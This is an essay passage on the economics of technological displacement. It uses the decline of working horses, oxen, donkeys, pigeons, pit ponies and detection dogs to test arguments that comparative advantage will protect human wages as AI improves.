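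Ploughing with horses also took more of a driver's time per acre. Suppose a driver ploughs two acres a day with two horses, or five with a tractor. An acre then takes half a day of the driver's time with horses and a fifth of a day with a tractor. If wages rise by a dollar a day, the cost of ploughing an acre rises by 50 cents with horses and 20 cents with a tractor. Higher wages therefore make horses a worse buy compared with tractors, even if the horses work as well as before.

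Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested how much this mattered. In their model, a farmer freely rents the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. The farmer needs labour to work the horses, drive the tractors and do everything else. They used actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, and estimated how much tractors had improved using the prices and specifications of almost all the tractor models on sale between 1919 and 1955.

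They found that tractors were a very good substitute for horses. When horse power became 1 per cent more expensive relative to tractor power, farmers shifted the ratio between the two by about 5.5 per cent towards tractors. Farmers could save labour more easily by using more tractors than by using more horses, so rising wages favoured tractors. Real farm wages were stagnant from 1910 until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors likewise spread more slowly in the Depression and faster in the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that horses became unprofitable only when wages rose.

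Their own results suggest a weaker claim, that higher wages hastened the end of the working horse but better tractors did more to bring it about. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 per cent fewer tractors in the late 1950s than there really were. That is a large effect, but most of the tractors would still have come. Holding the quality of tractors at its 1910 level makes the prediction far worse in every decade.

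The model has weaknesses too. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test the model. In those years it tracks the number of tractors closely, but after 1940 its number of horses falls faster than the actual number did. It also doesn't count the hours spent on animal care separately. Including them would probably make wages matter more, since a tractor needs hardly any of that labour.

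Manuelli and Seshadri dispute Olmstead and Rhode's claim that falling horse prices slowed the spread of tractors. In their model, holding horse prices at their 1910 level makes almost no difference to tractor adoption, because buying a horse was a small part of the cost of using it. If they are right, lower horse prices could offset only a small fall in the value of horses' work, and horses stayed in use as long as they did mainly because early tractors could not do all their jobs.

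### The argument that people are different

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth dismissed as nonsensical the idea that robots could have a comparative advantage in everything. The law of comparative advantage, they wrote, strongly suggests that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform". The economics blogger Noah Smith went further in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepted that AI may become better than people at every task, but argued that most people could still have well-paid jobs. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), the economist Josh Hendrickson argued that people should not fear a future in which machines do everything.

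Their combined argument is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. AI will never be unlimited, so its owners will save it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Wages and the price of computing power will adjust until it pays to hire people for that work, and a richer society will keep inventing new tasks. The work will also pay enough to live on, provided that AI's demand for resources does not make the things people need unaffordable. Smith includes that condition, while Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth argue only that people will have useful tasks and do not discuss pay.

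### Useful work can pay too little

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage is correct, but it also applied to horses. It would still hold if people kept a comparative advantage in just a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages, a possibility raised in *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, a reply to a more hopeful essay by David Oks.

Hendrickson's own formula shows how. He writes $w$ for the wage, $c$ for the price of a unit of computing power, and $L(j)$ and $A(j)$ for how much of task $j$ a worker and a unit of AI can do. Employers will give the task to people if

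$$\frac{w}{L(j)} < \frac{c}{A(j)}$$

Hendrickson equates this condition with having a comparative advantage. It is really a comparison of costs, and rearranging it gives a ceiling on the wage:

$$w < c \times \frac{L(j)}{A(j)}$$

This is the same condition that applied to keeping a horse, except that the employer pays a wage instead of upkeep. A worker's best task is the one with the highest wage ceiling, but the formula allows even that ceiling to fall below the cost of living. If AI becomes twice as productive at everything and the price of computing power stays the same, the ceiling falls by half. If that price also doubles, the ceiling does not change.

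Hendrickson expects the price of computing power to rise as AI improves, because more people will want to use AI. He also expects wages to fall relative to that price, which in his account is how people keep their comparative advantage. He concedes that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone ends up at subsistence, but argues that firms will invest in new tasks for people. The outcome therefore depends on how scarce computing power stays and on whether firms create those new tasks.

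### Will computing power stay scarce?

Smith uses a doctor's appointment to illustrate the effect of scarce computing power. Suppose the computing power for an hour's appointment would produce $1,000 of value if AI used it to see a patient, but $2,000 if AI used it for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Using AI as the doctor gives up $1,000 of value, so AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Smith adds that people in a society made enormously rich by AI would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

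The human doctor is safe only because the computing power costs $2,000. If more of it becomes available, people will start using it for less valuable things, and its price will fall. Suppose it falls to $700. An AI appointment worth $1,000 then leaves the patient $300 better off, while the human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The patient would choose the AI even if the human worked for nothing. Rich patients would choose it too, since they have no reason to pay $2,000 when something better costs $700.

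Smith's readers raised this objection at once. One commenter expected computing power to become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had. Smith replied that no amount of abundance would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argued that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so the opportunity cost of using AI (the value of its best alternative use) keeps rising.

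This reply confuses the total value of AI with the value of a little more of it. Motor transport made the world much richer and people wanted far more of it, but manufacturers met the demand by building more lorries. The price of hiring a lorry for a day therefore stayed close to the daily cost of building and running one, however valuable the most important loads were. The price of computing power can keep rising only if something stops suppliers from meeting demand by building more.

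According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Smith infers that computing power has its own bottlenecks, unrelated to energy. But an expensive factory can still make cheap chips if it makes enough of them, and the price of a calculation has fallen for decades while factories became more expensive. Bottlenecks could still protect wages for some years, since chip factories take a long time to build. But a slow changeover does not give permanent protection, as horses lost their work even though farmers used them alongside tractors for several decades.

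### Poor work and wasted materials

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman raised a different set of objections in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. In Ricardo's example, cloth is equally good whoever makes it, but Newman would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. For many jobs, explaining the task to a person would take longer than having an AI do it. Most jobs also use up something valuable, and an AI may get more out of it than a person can.

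A reader answered that people would be much cheaper than AI, because demand for AI to work on fusion power and cure diseases would make it too expensive for ordinary work. That argument works if AI is only faster, since low wages can make up for slow work, but they often cannot make up for bad work. In Smith's example, a doctor who is a fifth as fast as the AI can charge up to $140 when the computing power costs $700. If the AI is five times as good in a single appointment, the doctor cannot charge anything, as the patient's choice above shows. The reader's argument also depends on computing power staying very expensive, so it is no stronger than Smith's.

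Horses provide some evidence for Newman's point about materials. Olmstead and Rhode note that two horses might plough an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but plough fewer acres before the season ended. A slow team therefore limited how much land a farmer could use. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the farmers who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of 120 acres each. For these farmers, the cost of using horses had included the value of the crops they could not plant.

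Someone who accepts all of this can still doubt that AI will take over whole jobs. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of radiologists. Algorithms have beaten them at reading chest X-rays, but a radiologist also talks to the patient, works with other doctors and decides whether an abnormality needs treatment. Farm horses likewise stayed in use after the Fordson arrived because it could do only some of their work. This is a good argument about AI that does part of a job, but it does not support Smith's case, which is meant to hold even if AI is better at every part.

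### New tasks for people, or for machines

Hendrickson argues that the list of tasks is not fixed. As AI raises output and income, businesses will divide work more finely and invent new products, and falling wages will give them a reason to look for work that people can do. Smith points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the standard economic account of this process in *Automation and New Tasks*. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which always reduces labour's share of income and may reduce the demand for labour. The creation of new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage always raises both. How workers have fared depends on which process was faster, and American workers did worse in the three decades before the article than they had earlier. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth to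 faster automation (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth. This is evidence that new tasks matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they arrive whenever workers need them.

New tasks must also suit the worker. Horses did the carting that railways created only until vans could do it. Horses had become very cheap by 1925, which should have encouraged people to find new uses for them, but nobody found enough to keep them employed. If AI can do essentially everything people do, it can probably do most new tasks from the start. Hendrickson could answer that people will be cheap enough to get some of those tasks anyway, but the ceiling on wages would still apply.

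Smith himself worries about how quickly people could switch. AI could take over medicine for ten years, until rising demand for AI in other work made human doctors worthwhile again, but by then the medical schools would have shrunk. Newman thinks the best jobs for people might change too fast for anyone to train for them.

### Competition for land and energy

Smith accepts the most serious objection. Comparative advantage protects people if AI is limited by something they do not need, such as computing power. People can think or dig without chips, but they need energy and land. If AI becomes valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or even food.

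People's wages could hold up well when measured in things that AI makes cheaply, just as a day's ploughing always freed 10 ton-miles of haulage. AI could even make food and housing cheaper by finding better ways to produce them. But both need land and energy, and a wage that buys plenty of legal advice might still not cover the rent. Smith thinks horses lost out in this way, because other uses competed for urban land and for the human time spent caring for horses. There is good evidence that human time mattered, but urban land can explain at most the loss of town horses, and most American horses lived on farms.

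Markets have sent resources to richer, distant buyers before, leaving local people without enough. Smith mentions the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. A much worse case is India in the late nineteenth century, where growing crops for sale is thought to have aggravated a famine that killed millions.

Smith replies that governments would step in by taxing the owners of AI or limiting how much energy it can use. He hopes they won't need to, since limits on chip production might hold AI back before energy does. Newman answers that the argument then rests on a prediction that people will not be allowed to starve, and no longer on a law of economics. Newman is right, and Smith has moved closer to his view. When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that the real economic danger was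 AI taking the land and energy people need, and that the article could be read as a case for limiting data centres. Smith also assumes that people will own AI and receive its profits, though he worries that they might not.

Hendrickson's main example shows why it matters who owns the resources. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Adam then discovers a technology that lets him grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, while Betty gives up only 2, so Betty should keep growing bananas. Hendrickson concludes that Adam's discovery does not put her out of work.

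The example leaves out the land. Suppose Betty grows her bananas in a field that Adam could farm in addition to his own. Her 5 bananas are worth at most 20 carrots to Adam, but he could grow 80 carrots there, so he can offer far more for the field than she can earn from it. If Betty owns the field, she can rent it to him and live better than she did by farming. If she is a tenant, her landlord will rent it to Adam instead, and she will have no land on which to use her comparative advantage in bananas.

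## Draft and pack animals that still work where machines cost more

American farmers sold their horses when tractor work became cheap compared with the horses' upkeep. In much of the world, animals are still the cheaper choice, at least for some jobs. Africa has about 33 million donkeys, according to The Donkey Sanctuary's *African Union leaders agree to ban on donkey slaughter*, and Ethiopia has more than any other country. India has over 30 million working bullocks (oxen), according to census figures in Down To Earth's *Bullish turn* (March 2022). These animals have a niche, a limited range of jobs or places where the older worker is still better or cheaper. But India had about twice as many working bullocks in 1997, and China has lost most of its donkeys since 1990, so the niche can shrink quickly.

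### What keeps the machines away

A tractor costs a lot to buy but little to run for each extra hour, so it is worth owning only if it is used often. In India that means more than 400 hours a year, far more work than a two-hectare farm has. Fuel and spare parts may also be a day's journey away. Tractors overturn on steep slopes and stones break their ploughs, which is one reason farmers in the Ethiopian highlands still use a type of ox-drawn plough that dates back some 3,000 years. On light, sandy soil, a pair of small oxen is strong enough, so a tractor's extra power is worth little.

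Animals are also cheap to keep in these places. Oxen can eat crop stalks and graze on common land, and the relatives who look after them often have few chances to earn money elsewhere. Harrigan's *Refining Animal Traction* finds that few farmers in Burkina Faso can use a tractor profitably because farms are small, spare land is scarce and labour is plentiful. Farmers with oxen are privileged compared with the 70 per cent who have only hand tools and hope to get draft animals one day.

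The use of pack mules depends less on low wages than on the lack of a road. Where lorries cannot go, the alternatives are porters and helicopters, and a mule is much cheaper than a helicopter. The Indian Army still supplies some Himalayan posts by mule, and the US Marine Corps has long taught mule packing at its mountain training centre in California. When a new road opens, mules immediately lose most of their advantage on that route. The Indian Army has also begun to use all-terrain vehicles, drones and four-legged robots. India's livestock census counted 57 per cent fewer mules in 2019 than in 2012, and 61 per cent fewer donkeys.

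### Farmers who took up oxen in the age of the tractor

In much of Africa, the use of oxen for farm work does not predate the tractor. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, traced the sources of farm power at a set of African villages through the twentieth century. In the early 1900s, nearly all relied on human muscle alone, except two sites in Ethiopia and one in Zambia. Mudamburi and Starkey, in *Draft animal issues, constraints and opportunities in Africa*, write that colonial governments and settlers' economies brought ox ploughs and carts to many other parts of sub-Saharan Africa.

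Preparing a hectare takes about 500 hours by hand, about 60 with oxen, and only a few with a tractor. Oxen therefore save a farmer most of the time a tractor would, at a fraction of the price. By the early 1990s more than 80 per cent of farms in southern Mali used animal power, which had spread through parts of French-speaking West Africa over the previous twenty years. In the same decades many state tractor schemes elsewhere in Africa collapsed. Oxen did not spread everywhere, because tsetse flies carry a disease that kills or weakens cattle across much of Central Africa, and farmers who cleared new forest plots every few years had too many stumps to plough.

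So people can start using animals for a job decades after the invention of the machine that is supposed to replace them. The oxen took over work from people, as machines took over work from horses elsewhere, but those people usually owned the oxen.

### The budget of an ox team in Ghana

For *Animal Traction in Ghana*, Houssou and Kolavalli collected figures from thirty farmers in Ghana's dry north in 2012. A pair of bullocks cost 1,300 cedis, and a plough and yoke cost a little over 400. Upkeep was 433 cedis a year, and each acre ploughed cost another 10. On average the farmers ploughed 9 acres of their own and 8 for other people, who paid 28 cedis an acre. *Animal traction*, a Rural 21 article by the same two researchers and two colleagues, puts tractor ploughing at 86 cedis a hectare, or about 35 an acre.

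Such a farmer could keep the oxen, or sell them and hire a tractor for the 9 acres. The better choice depends partly on how the animals' value changes. A tractor loses value as it ages, but a pair of bullocks at the end of its working life sold for about 2,000 cedis, 700 more than it cost. If the pair works for five years (an assumption, since the survey gives no figure), the gain is 140 cedis a year.

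| Keeping a pair of oxen instead of hiring a tractor | Cedis a year |
|---|---|
| Tractor hire saved on 9 acres, at 35 | +315 |
| Earned on 8 acres for neighbours, at 28 | +224 |
| Rise in the pair's resale value | +140 |
| Cost of ploughing 17 acres, at 10 | −170 |
| Upkeep | −433 |
| Gain from keeping the oxen | +76 |

The oxen have only a small advantage. Interest on the money tied up in them, or wear on the plough, could wipe out the gain, while carting goods outside the ploughing season would add to it. Without the rise in resale value, the farmer would lose 64 cedis a year.

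Houssou and Kolavalli are more optimistic. They report that an owner covers the team's costs by ploughing 12 acres. Their figures imply about 24, because each acre ploughed for hire leaves 18 cedis towards an upkeep of 433. Twelve would be enough if ploughing had to cover only half the upkeep, which may be reasonable for animals that also pull carts. Rural 21 also reports that 17 of 24 owners who hired out their teams made a profit. It puts the price of ploughing a hectare at 69 cedis with oxen and 86 with a tractor, but these are prices to the customer and don't show that 69 cedis covers the owner's costs.

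A fairly small fall in the price of tractor hire reverses the result. If the price fell by a fifth, to 28 cedis an acre, the farmer would save less on the home fields and have to charge the neighbours less. Taking 7 cedis off each of the 17 acres turns the gain of 76 cedis into a loss of 43. The farmer would break even if the price fell by about 13 per cent. A rise of about 18 per cent in upkeep would also wipe out the gain, as would losing the neighbours' custom.

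Oxen are likely to cost more to keep as the country gets richer. The boys who used to drive them now go to school, and the farmers complained of a shortage of drivers. Higher wages similarly pushed American farmers away from horses. But the 35-cedi price helps a farmer only if a tractor is available. Tractors were scarce in northern Ghana at the start of the season, when a farmer who started late could lose part of the crop, and a used tractor with a plough cost 17,000 cedis. So a farmer could have good reason to keep oxen even at a small loss on paper.

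### India's bullocks and the hired tractor

Draught animals, most of them bullocks, supplied 71 per cent of the energy used on Indian farms in 1961 but only 23 per cent in 1991, according to an estimate that Down To Earth cites. Their share fell even though about 86 per cent of India's farms are smaller than two hectares and few of their owners could afford a tractor. Many small farmers found it cheaper to hire a tractor for a few hours than to feed two bullocks all year.

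Shrivastava, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) found in *Long term study of declining animal usage in Indian agriculture* that the number of draught animals in four villages in central India fell by 76 to 90 per cent between 1992–93 and 2008–09. Most of the fall came in the first six years. A pair of bullocks took nearly five days to plough a hectare, while a tractor took five hours. Farmers also mentioned the cost of fodder and young people's reluctance to do the work.

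Survey methods may partly explain the six-year collapse. The recorded human population of the villages fell by 14 to 43 per cent over the same six years, which suggests that the later surveys may have covered fewer households. But the number of animals per resident still fell by 58 to 88 per cent over the whole period, so most of the decline was probably real.

Once the bullocks lost one job, they cost more to use for the others. Tiwari et al. report in the Indian Journal of Agricultural Sciences that an Indian pair once worked 1,200 to 1,800 hours a year and now works 300 to 500. So each hour of work has to cover almost four times as much upkeep. Weeding had kept horses in work on American maize farms, but the jobs left for bullocks in India were often too few to keep a pair busy.

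Government subsidies also helped the tractor, so the decline in animal use is not due to the machine's advantages alone. The decline is also incomplete. Another article in Down To Earth estimates that 65 per cent of India's cultivated land still depends partly on animal power. On much of that land animals do only some of the work, since *Bullish turn* estimates that they meet the power needs of around 20 per cent of the sown area. The stronger argument for the bullock is timing. Someone who owns a pair can start when the rain comes, while someone waiting for a hired tractor may lose the moisture in the soil. In Kanadia, one of the four villages, farmers had gone back to some bullock-drawn tools by the last survey, and Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that they could not get tractors when they needed them.

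There are also small revivals of animal labour. Simhachalam, a farmer in Andhra Pradesh, weeds other people's fields with bullocks for 750 rupees a hectare. The job takes six hours, while weeding by hand takes two days and costs about 1,600 rupees. His bullocks are taking work from people, not from tractors. But the research programme behind many of the new bullock-drawn tools had trained only about 22,000 farmers in four years, in a country with more than 30 million bullocks.

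Animals don't always get the work, even when they cost less. Food For Mzansi reports that in villages in South Africa's Eastern Cape, ploughing a garden costs 300 to 400 rand with animals and 500 to 600 rand with a tractor, but most households hire the tractor. They then hire horses, mules or donkeys for planting and weeding. Villagers no longer use cattle for draft work.

### When the machine shrinks to fit the plot

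Asian factories now sell two-wheel tractors, which the driver walks behind, for fields too small for large tractors, and even smaller tillers for hillside terraces. In Nepal a mini-tiller has sold for about $340 to $625. Two-wheel tractors have replaced draught animals in Bangladesh and do 80 per cent of the land preparation there, according to agri benchmark's *Drivers for Adoption of Mechanization in Smallholder Farming Systems*. Bangladeshi farms did not have to grow larger before two-wheel tractors replaced the animals.

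These machines have weaknesses that slow the replacement of oxen. They work well in wet rice fields but often lack the power for heavy, dry soil, and stones damage them. Farmers in much of Africa rejected earlier models, partly because they had too little work for them.

The two-wheel tractor may do most to displace oxen by making ploughing unnecessary. *Crop Productivity, Nutritional and Economic Benefits of No-Till Systems* (2022) reports trials on 41 Ethiopian farms over three seasons. Each farmer ploughed one plot four or five times with oxen before sowing. On the plot next to it, the farmer sprayed weedkiller, and a two-wheel tractor pulled a planter that put the seed straight into unploughed soil. The unploughed plots earned $358 to $385 more per hectare with maize and $230 to $453 more with wheat.

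The trials cannot separate the effect of the tractor from the effects of the weedkiller and of not ploughing, and on sandy soils in the drier areas wheat yields were no better. Oxen can also pull planters and light soil-openers, so farmers could stop ploughing and keep their animals. But a pair would then have much less work to do, and an Ethiopian pair needs about nine tonnes of forage a year.

### Donkeys worth more for their skins

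China had 11 million donkeys in 1990 and just under 2 million in 2021, according to the campaign group Species Unite in *Victory! Donkey Skin Trade Banned by African Union*. Over that period, Chinese wages rose greatly and small vehicles and farm machines spread through the countryside, which would have reduced the number of working donkeys even without the hide trade. But donkeys were also slaughtered for their hides, which are boiled to produce a gelatine used in ejiao, a traditional Chinese medicine. Demand for ejiao grew as people became richer. The totals don't show how much of the decline came from each cause.

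The hide trade then turned to donkeys that still had plenty of work. Species Unite estimates that four to six million donkeys are slaughtered for their skins each year, about a tenth of the world's donkeys. Many came from Africa, where families use donkeys to carry water and firewood and to take crops to market.

A hide buyer can end a donkey's working life even if no machine could do its work more cheaply. In a hypothetical case, a donkey earns its owner $40 a year more than its upkeep and has five working years left. Its future work is worth at most $200 to the owner, so $250 for the hide is a good offer. But the money may not help for long, because the price of a replacement rises as more owners sell, and a family that sold may end up carrying water on foot. If the donkey is stolen, its owner gets no money.

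High prices did not encourage donkey breeding the way they do with beef cattle, because a female donkey carries a single foal for about a year and the foal then takes several more years to grow up. Buyers could get skins sooner by going to another country.

Several African countries tried to stop the trade in donkey skins on their own, but they mostly failed because enforcement was weak and smugglers took the animals across the nearest border, according to ChinaFile's *Why the African Union Stopped the Donkey Hide Trade with China*. On 18 February 2024, the heads of state of the 55-member African Union (AU) agreed to ban the slaughter of donkeys for their skins across the continent. The ban lasts 15 years, according to Species Unite.

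The AU left member states and regional bodies to write the rules implementing the ban, and Reuters' *How China’s demand for donkey hide is devastating African communities* reported that many expected illegal trade to continue. The Donkey Sanctuary's *Movement to ban donkey slaughter gathers pace* reports that the AU's agriculture commissioner later wrote to every member urging them to act. In 2025 African ministers signed a declaration in Abidjan supporting the ban and the first continent-wide strategy for donkeys, according to allAfrica's *Africa Unites to End Donkey Skin Trade in Abidjan Declaration*.

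Animal welfare groups campaigned hard for the ban, but much of the case for it was that rural people depended on donkeys for their living. Governments protected donkeys because the animals were still useful to people they had some reason to listen to. If small motor vehicles become cheap enough in rural Africa, that reason for protecting donkeys will weaken.

### How long such a niche lasts

These animals keep their work only while machines are expensive, unsuitable or absent, and they control none of those conditions. Cheap tractor hire can end the work even if no small farmer buys a tractor. The work also tends to disappear as people get richer, because higher wages raise the cost of keeping an animal and attract sellers of machines. It can still last a long time, as in India, where machines have been replacing bullocks since at least the 1960s and tens of millions of the animals remain.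 In a single village, though, most can disappear within a decade or two.

Human work in places or tasks that AI and robots reach late would have similar protection. A roofer in a remote town may keep working for years after a robot can do the job, because bringing the robot there costs more than the roofer's wage. But this protection lasts only while the wage stays below the robot's cost, so it gives the roofer no way to share in rising prosperity. It could also end sooner than it did for the bullock. Computer work has hardly any of this protection, since customers can hire AI by the minute almost anywhere with an internet connection. Physical work has more, because someone has to build, deliver and repair the robots, and stairs and cramped attics may stop them as stony hillsides stop tractors. People who lose other jobs may move into the work that remains and push down its pay, much as unwanted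 horses from northern farms and cities lowered prices in the American South. Where cost is the only obstacle, a decade or two of protection seems more plausible than several generations, though the animals' record is too uneven to support a firm number.

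## Animals whose senses and judgment were hard to replace

A customs dog can smell drugs through a suitcase, and a guide dog can judge whether a road is safe to cross. For a long time, no machine could do either job at any price. This made the dogs safer from replacement than the oxen of northern Ghana, whose owners could have hired a tractor if one had been cheap enough. Messenger pigeons and the canaries in coal mines also had unusual abilities, but they lost their work completely. Unlike the dogs' jobs, which needed several abilities at once, theirs mostly needed one.

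### Four jobs that ended

From the sixteenth century, British cooks used short-legged dogs to turn roasting meat. The dog ran inside a wheel near the ceiling, and a belt carried the motion to the spit. The work took little strength but had to be steady. A roasting jack, driven by a falling weight, was just as steady and needed no feeding. Jacks were common well before 1800, so dogs and jacks overlapped for generations. Turnspit dogs were scarce by about 1850 and had died out by 1900.

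Messenger pigeons lasted much longer after their rival, the telegraph, appeared. A homing pigeon carries a small message in one direction only, back to its loft. In 1850 Paul Julius Reuter, who later founded the news agency, used pigeons to carry share prices across a gap in the telegraph line between Aachen and Brussels, until the gap closed the following year. Armies kept pigeons because shellfire cut telephone wires and the enemy could listen in on radio messages. The United States sent more than 15,000 trained pigeons to its forces in Europe in the First World War, and British breeders gave over 200,000 young birds to the armed services in the Second. The US Army closed its pigeon service in 1957, and the Navy kept pigeon trainers until 1961 in case its radios failed.

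In 1895 the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking small warm-blooded animals into mines to warn of carbon monoxide, which people cannot smell. Canaries suited this work because they breathe so fast that they collapse before a miner feels ill. British mines used them from about 1896 and began to phase them out in 1986, when electronic detectors could do the same job and also show how much gas there was. A single ability can therefore protect a job for ninety years if the right sensor is hard to build, but mines had no other work for canaries once they had that sensor.

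Pit ponies were strong and could also walk through low, uneven tunnels and learn a route in the dark. The first record of ponies in a British mine dates from 1750. Mines used more of them after an 1842 law barred women, girls and young boys from working underground, and there were about 70,000 by 1913. Mechanical haulage then took over the main tunnels, while ponies kept working the short runs between the coal face and the main tunnel. Engineers eventually replaced them there too, by changing the mine so that conveyors reached the face rather than by building a machine that could walk like a pony. The state coal board had only 55 ponies left in 1984, and what was probably the last one in a British coal mine retired in 1999.

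### Guide dogs and sheepdogs

A guide dog leads a blind person around obstacles, stops at kerbs, and disobeys if its owner tells it to walk in front of a car. The first guide dog school opened in Germany in 1916 for soldiers blinded in the First World War. Blind people can now use talking maps and phones that describe what is in front of the camera, but neither can steer a person through a crowd.

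Several groups have tested robots that might replace guide dogs. In 2021 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had a four-legged robot lead blindfolded people by a leash through narrow indoor passages. A University of Glasgow team later tried a talking robot with blind and partially sighted volunteers in a museum. In 2024 engineers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University were testing a six-legged robot that could recognise traffic lights, which guide dogs cannot do. These trials suggest a robot could plausibly do much of a guide dog's work. But leading someone around a museum is much easier than getting them safely across busy roads every day for years, and short trials cannot show how reliably a robot would do that.

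Sheepdogs face more immediate competition. A good one can gather sheep that its shepherd cannot see, and it keeps its distance if the flock is nervous. By 2019 some New Zealand farmers were moving sheep and cattle with drones that played recorded barking. One of them told reporters that a drone did in 45 minutes a job that used to take two people and two teams of dogs two hours. That is one farmer's estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. Drones also run out of battery quickly and cannot push a stubborn ewe through a gate.

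The bigger threat to herding dogs, at least on cattle farms, may be a collar that tracks each cow by satellite and steers it with sounds, vibrations and mild electric shocks. Farmers already use such collars to keep cows inside invisible fences and send them to be milked. The collar has almost none of a dog's abilities, but farmers who use it need dogs much less, just as mines with conveyors did not need ponies.

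### Dogs' noses against electronic noses

An electronic nose is a set of chemical sensors that each react to a different range of vapours. Software, often a machine-learning model, learns which pattern of readings goes with a disease, a drug or a corpse. Researchers judge both dogs and instruments by their sensitivity, the percentage of real targets they find, and their specificity, the percentage of harmless samples they ignore, so low specificity means many false alarms.

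*A case study comparing the detection ability of cadaver detection dogs* (Brown, Alahakone and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. The researchers buried a donated body about 60 centimetres deep near Sydney, left it for 98 days, and then searched for it on six days over the next two months. They used three police dogs, though never all on the same day. On the last five search days, they repeated the search after poking holes in the soil to let the smell out.

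After the probing, the dogs alerted at the grave in all seven runs, and the electronic nose responded on all five days. Without probing, the dogs alerted in four of nine runs, and the electronic nose responded on about half the days. The study counts two of those four alerts as false positives because the electronic nose had detected nothing, but the body was there, so the dogs may have smelled what it missed. The dogs could also have remembered where the grave was, but memory is unlikely to explain most of the results, since dogs that had ignored the grave found it once the soil had holes in it.

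The instrument had a much easier task than the dogs. A researcher held it about 15 centimetres above a known grave, while the dogs started roughly 150 metres away and had to find the grave. The instrument also sometimes responded over an empty control grave, probably because soil naturally gives off nitrogen and sulphur compounds. One grave and three dogs are too few to give reliable percentages, but the study compares the instrument with the dogs fairly closely and shows how much of the search someone else must do before the instrument can help.

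There is far more data on cancer. *eNose technologies in the detection of cancer* (Neugut and Neugut, 2026) combined 37 studies that tested an electronic nose on patients whose samples had not been used to train it. Overall sensitivity was 85.9 per cent and specificity 83.6 per cent. The paper also describes results from dogs. In a 2004 trial, six dogs picked out the urine of bladder cancer patients 41 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent expected by chance. In 2015, a team in Milan led by Gianluigi Taverna reported that two German Shepherds detected prostate cancer from urine with 99.3 per cent sensitivity and 98.2 per cent specificity. When Taverna and colleagues tested an electronic nose on the same disease in 2022, its sensitivity was 85.2 per cent and its specificity 79.1 per cent.

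This gap matters in screening. Suppose 1,000 men take the test and ten of them have prostate cancer. At the reported accuracy rates, the dogs would find all ten and wrongly flag about 18 healthy men, while the electronic nose would find eight or nine and wrongly flag about 207. However, the two studies used different patients, and the dog results came from two exceptional dogs, so a full screening service might not match them.

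Dogs were still not adopted as a diagnostic test for cancer. Neugut and Neugut cite the cost of using dogs on a large scale, ethical concerns, and doubts about whether American regulators would approve an animal as a diagnostic test. Researchers instead took the dogs' success as evidence that cancer has a smell and began building a machine to detect it. A worker who outperforms a machine may still not be hired if customers cannot buy the work in the form and quantity they need.

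Dogs have kept their work in security. Euronews' *Sniffing out trouble* (September 2026) still described customs dogs in Uzbekistan as vital. *Exploring ideal scent detection dog characteristics for successful professional deployment* (Roulaux, Vinke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which dogs' sensitivity ranged from 72 to 100 per cent and their specificity from 91 to 99 per cent. Across 52 studies of electronic noses that tested breath for cancer, sensitivity ranged from 48 to 96 per cent and specificity from 10 to 100 per cent. The dogs' results varied less, but the tasks were different, so the ranges don't show how much better dogs would do in a direct comparison.

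Dogs do less well when the test resembles real work. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (2025) tested 56 dogs and their handlers in three places. In one, the teams had a false alert rate of 15 per cent in realistic searches but also performed best overall, which suggests that they found more explosives partly because they alerted more readily.

### Why the nose is not enough

Few dogs can do this work, although nearly all have an excellent nose. In Japan, only 30 per cent of dogs that start drug-detection training finish it. In a Swedish study that Roulaux and colleagues cite, 10.9 per cent of 797 Labradors and 1.3 per cent of 1,310 German Shepherds were judged suitable for detection work.

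Roulaux and colleagues interviewed 110 people in the Netherlands who train or handle detection dogs, most of them professionals. They asked on which of 24 characteristics an actual dog should barely differ from the ideal. The professionals were least willing to compromise on eight. They wanted a dog that is confident, persistent, resilient, independent and hard to distract, that is not neurotic or insecure, and that prefers to search by scent instead of sight. Only the last of these concerns smell. The 24 characteristics didn't include how well a dog can smell, so the answers show that the job requires much more than a good sense of smell, but not that smell matters less.

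It is hard to build a substitute for an ability that nobody can fully describe, and even experts have not always known what a dog was responding to. *In Dogs We Trust?*, a history of mine-detecting dogs, describes early experiments meant to prove that the dogs worked by smell. Researchers added strong odours such as aniseed to the targets' hiding places, but no odour disrupted the dogs consistently. The dogs could even find a lump of breezeblock hidden in a well made of the same breezeblock. The experimental set-up may have given them some other clue.

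Dogs' remaining advantages over electronic noses are practical. *Termite Detection Techniques in Embankment Maintenance* (2025) compares ways of finding termites in dams and riverbanks. Electronic noses are portable and easy to automate, but changes in temperature and humidity interfere with them. Dogs struggle in heavy rain and extreme temperatures, tire, and need a handler who can interpret their behaviour. But a dog can walk to the target and decide for itself where to search next.

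### New jobs for rats

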